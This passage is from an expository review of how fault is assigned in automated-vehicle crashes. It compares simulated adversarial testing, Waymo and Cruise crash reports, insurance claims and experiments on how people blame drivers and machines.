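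"Unbiased" here means the result agrees with the simulated natural traffic, which may differ from real traffic. A move that never appears in the records has a probability of zero, so the test never includes it. A kind of cut-in that happens once in 100,000 lane changes is probably missing from a sample of 14,000. Simulated drivers also choose their moves independently of one another each second, and they cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², although real drivers do in emergencies.

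The resulting crash rate also includes crashes that other drivers caused. Feng and colleagues divide crashes into five types by who hit whom, but note that the tested system may run into another car because that car cut in recklessly. The weighting works for any kind of event, so a tester could count only the crashes that a reference driver would have avoided and estimate the system's attributable crashes per million miles. The crash counts of Zhang and colleagues cannot be converted into such a rate, because their challenger did not draw its moves from known probabilities.

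*TeraSim* (2025) also used naturalistic traffic to estimate a crash rate, for the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. Even with exact information about its surroundings, the software crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Without fault labels, nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to Autoware's mistakes rather than the simulated drivers around it.

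### Frequent, lawful and acceptable behaviour

Feng and colleagues accepted records of driving at up to 40 m/s (89 mph), although the highest speed limit in Michigan is 75 mph. Simulated drivers that copy these records can therefore speed too. This is realistic, because many real drivers speed, and a tested system has to cope with it. But a challenger that speeds into a crash is still breaking the law.

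Short following gaps are harder to classify. In one example state from Feng and colleagues, a car is 30 metres behind another, with both travelling at 30 m/s. That gap is just long enough to avoid a German fine, but far below both the German rule of thumb and the RSS distance. Whether other drivers find it acceptable may depend on whether the traffic is heavy or the follower has an empty lane to move into.

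A sequence of moves can also be very unusual even if each move is ordinary. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 100 chance of changing lanes at the same moment as the car beside it. If the moves are independent, the chance of doing this four times in a row is 1 in 100 million. A challenger that shadows the tested system for three minutes could therefore pass a check on every move and still behave like almost no real driver. The weight of a run reflects this because it multiplies the probabilities together. Feng and colleagues suggest using low weights to find the most adversarial examples.

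### Comparing simulated crashes with real ones

A tester can check whether the crashes resemble real ones instead of checking the challenger's driving. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 1,049 crashes from DeepScenario, a public set of simulated tests of Apollo on San Francisco roads, with 282 reports of crashes involving companies' automated vehicles in California.

| Collision type | California reports | DeepScenario |
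|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Broadside | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Head-on | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| With an object, or other | 6.7% | 2.7% |

It rained in 49% of the simulated crashes but only 5% of the real ones. The difference arises mostly because DeepScenario used only sunny and rainy weather and explored both equally.

Song and colleagues also compared individual crashes on five characteristics: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. DeepScenario contained 24 combinations of these, 17 of which also appeared in the California reports. Song and colleagues conclude that the simulated crashes are similar to real ones even though the proportions differ.

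This similarity is weak because none of the five characteristics describes how anyone drove. Two rear-end crashes on a dry road in daylight count as identical even if one followed a reckless cut-in and the other happened at a red light. "Rear-end" also covers both an automated vehicle hitting the car ahead and one being hit from behind. Song and colleagues recommend that future comparisons include speeds, positions and manoeuvres, which any comparison of fault would need.

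### Who causes the crashes of driverless cars

American companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The reports include the company's description of the crash but no independent finding of fault, so researchers have to infer who was at fault.

For *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police and whether the automated vehicle was the "primary contributor". At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They considered 159 crashes definitely or possibly worth reporting. The table covers those that involved Waymo or Cruise vehicles in driverless operation. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, stopped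 its driverless service in October 2023.

| Was the automated vehicle the primary contributor? | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 6 |
| Maybe | 5 | 3 |
| No | 54 (84%) | 32 (78%) |
| Total | 64 | 41 |

Another road user therefore seems to have been mainly responsible for most of these crashes. However, Teoh and colleagues give detailed criteria for deciding whether a crash was worth reporting, but none for deciding who contributed most to it. An answer of "no" also does not mean that the automated vehicle did everything right, or that a careful driver could not have avoided the crash.

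Teoh and colleagues' results for rear-end crashes show why it is risky to assign fault by who hit whom. Of the 159 crashes, which include some with a human supervisor, 53 were rear-end crashes. The automated vehicle ran into another vehicle in three of these, but they considered it the primary contributor, or possibly so, in seven, including at least four in which it had not run into anyone.

The companies' descriptions can also bias the verdict. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to determine from the descriptions which vehicle struck the other, instructing it to use only the geometry of the contact. The model labelled the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where separate data on damaged areas indicated that it was. Jang attributes the errors to how operators frame the events. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but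 Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text, and nearly all the descriptions contained redactions.

Jang therefore used the damage data for the main comparison. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the ratio is 100 to 100, since each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

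A low ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely run into others, or that their sudden braking causes others to run into them. Jang considers the second explanation unlikely because driverless cars in these crashes were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% compared with 65%). This does not rule out sudden braking, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

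Rates per mile are better evidence. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were themselves hit from behind 40% less often. The first figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, and the second is just short of statistical significance. Still, even if sudden braking causes some extra crashes, Waymo's cars have not been hit from behind more often than human-driven ones.

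Waymo's overall crash rate is also lower than that of human drivers, though these rates count crashes regardless of who caused them. Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Jang summarises two studies by Waymo's researchers, published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One found that over 7.1 million miles, the company's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark. The other covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where many disputes about right of way arise.

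These comparisons have several limits. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate such rates. Nearly half of its crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the study lacked the mileage figures needed to correct for this. About half of Waymo's cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against the careful and competent driver that regulators have in mind.

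Waymo's early data suggested that other people caused most of its crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven with a human supervisor in the car. Of the 47 contacts, 18 happened on the road and 29 came from simulations of what the car would have done if its supervisor had not taken over. Waymo reported that another road user broke a rule or made a mistake in nearly all 47. These figures mainly describe software from 2019, but the simulations are still of interest because they included a step missing from the CARS replays. When the simulated car crossed another driver's recorded path, Waymo used a model of human reactions to estimate how that driver would have responded.

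### When the mistake is to stop

More recent crashes suggest that when a driverless car makes a mistake, it has often stopped in a bad place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 others, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more someone crashed into a moving Waymo. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. The article describes fault as mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

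One of the two crashes without contact is a good test of any fault rule. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Drivers went around it for more than two minutes, until an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

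The crash would not have happened without the Waymo's mistake, so by Chockler and Halpern's measure the Waymo has a degree of responsibility of 1. But a rule based on positions at impact would apply only to the SUV and the truck, as would RSS, which assigns responsibility only to vehicles that collide. A challenger rewarded for collisions with the tested system would never learn to produce this crash, and a test that counted only such collisions would not record it.

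Fault is also hard to assign when a car stops in a less dangerous place. In San Francisco, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped in a no-stopping zone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that one can ask whether the stop was lawful, or whether a taxi would have stopped there. Taxis often stop where they should not, so the two questions may have different answers, as they do for speeding.

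In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, and a human could not have slowed as quickly. If that is right, a reference driver who took over when the child appeared would have done worse, and the crash would not be attributable to the car. But it was drop-off time, and the car was 40 feet from a 15-mile-an-hour zone, so a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. A replay would show this only if it began before the child appeared.

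Test designers may well have helped remove the more ordinary failures before these cars reached the road, so crashes like these don't show that challengers are useless. But a developer who tests only for failures to brake or yield could miss a common kind of mistake in Waymo's recent record.

The record is also much thinner for other companies. Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts almost all the important information in its crash reports.

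### What an insurance claim shows about fault

Insurance claims are another way to estimate fault, because a claimant has to hold someone responsible. In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues compared claims against Waymo with a benchmark from the reinsurer Swiss Re, based on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving. According to the company's summary, quoted by Human Progress, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower. Compared with drivers of newer cars, which often have automatic emergency braking, they were 86% and 90% lower, according to Waymo (2024).

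The difference is large, but the estimate is uncertain because there were only two injury claims. Even if the expected figure of 26 is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The study also covers only a small part of Waymo's driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, nearly seven times as many as the study covers.

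A claim is better evidence of fault than a collision, because a driver who runs into a waiting Waymo has little reason to expect compensation. But a claim is only an allegation until someone decides it, and both injury claims were still open when Waymo published its summary. Even payment does not prove fault, since an insurer may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial. A driverless car can also be at fault without facing a claim. For example, after a crash like the one on the freeway, the two drivers who collided might make claims only against each other.

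### Whom people blame

Fault rules are supposed to reflect what people expect of drivers, so it matters whether they match how people assign blame. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two experiments in which participants judged mistakes by automated vehicles and human drivers. How much they blamed either one depended on how difficult the situation was. This supports comparing the tested system with a reference driver and excusing it when the situation was too hard for that driver. But participants blamed automated vehicles more than humans regardless of difficulty, even though some situations may be harder for a machine. To match these judgements, the reference driver would have to be better than a competent human.

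Experiments on cars that share control with a person seem at first to contradict the finding about difficulty. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people who read about a crash mainly blamed the human driver. They accepted that a driver whose mind had wandered was less aware and less able to intervene, but they held that driver just as responsible.

The two results may be compatible, because the difficulty in the first case comes from the situation rather than from a lapse by the driver, such as a wandering mind. A reference driver is always attentive, so a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided counts against the inattentive driver. Participants seem to have reasoned in much the same way. The result is still troubling, because automation makes it harder for people to stay attentive, and a standard that ignores this puts all the blame on the driver.

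*Intelligence brings responsibility* asked participants to rate the responsibility of a driver and an AI assistant, with the assistant either active or inactive. When there was a crash, an active assistant lowered the driver's rating by 28 points on average and raised the assistant's by 47 (0.54 and 0.95 standard deviations, measured as Cohen's d, a medium and a large effect). When there was no crash, the driver's rating fell by 43 points and the assistant's rose by 137 (0.95 and 3.49 standard deviations). In both cases the assistant's rating rose by more than the driver's fell, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility the way a court does.

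Studies disagree about whom people hold responsible when nobody in the car can take control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* cites several in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer if the occupant could not override it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites another in which people still held occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. It also describes a study by Zhai and colleagues in which participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. These results are compatible if the studies offered participants different parties to blame.

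Surveys about blame after a crash do not show whether a challenger's driving was socially acceptable. Zhang and colleagues defined acceptability by a fault rule, and Feng and colleagues checked whether simulated traffic resembled recordings. The human assessment in Song and colleagues' study was an interview with DeepScenario's lead author about the study's results. None of this shows what other drivers would think of a challenger.

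In a direct test, researchers would show drivers a mix of generated and recorded encounters without saying which were which. They would ask separately whether the other car's behaviour was common, lawful and acceptable, and who was to blame for any crash. They should also hide which car was automated, since drivers who knew might blame it more for the same driving.
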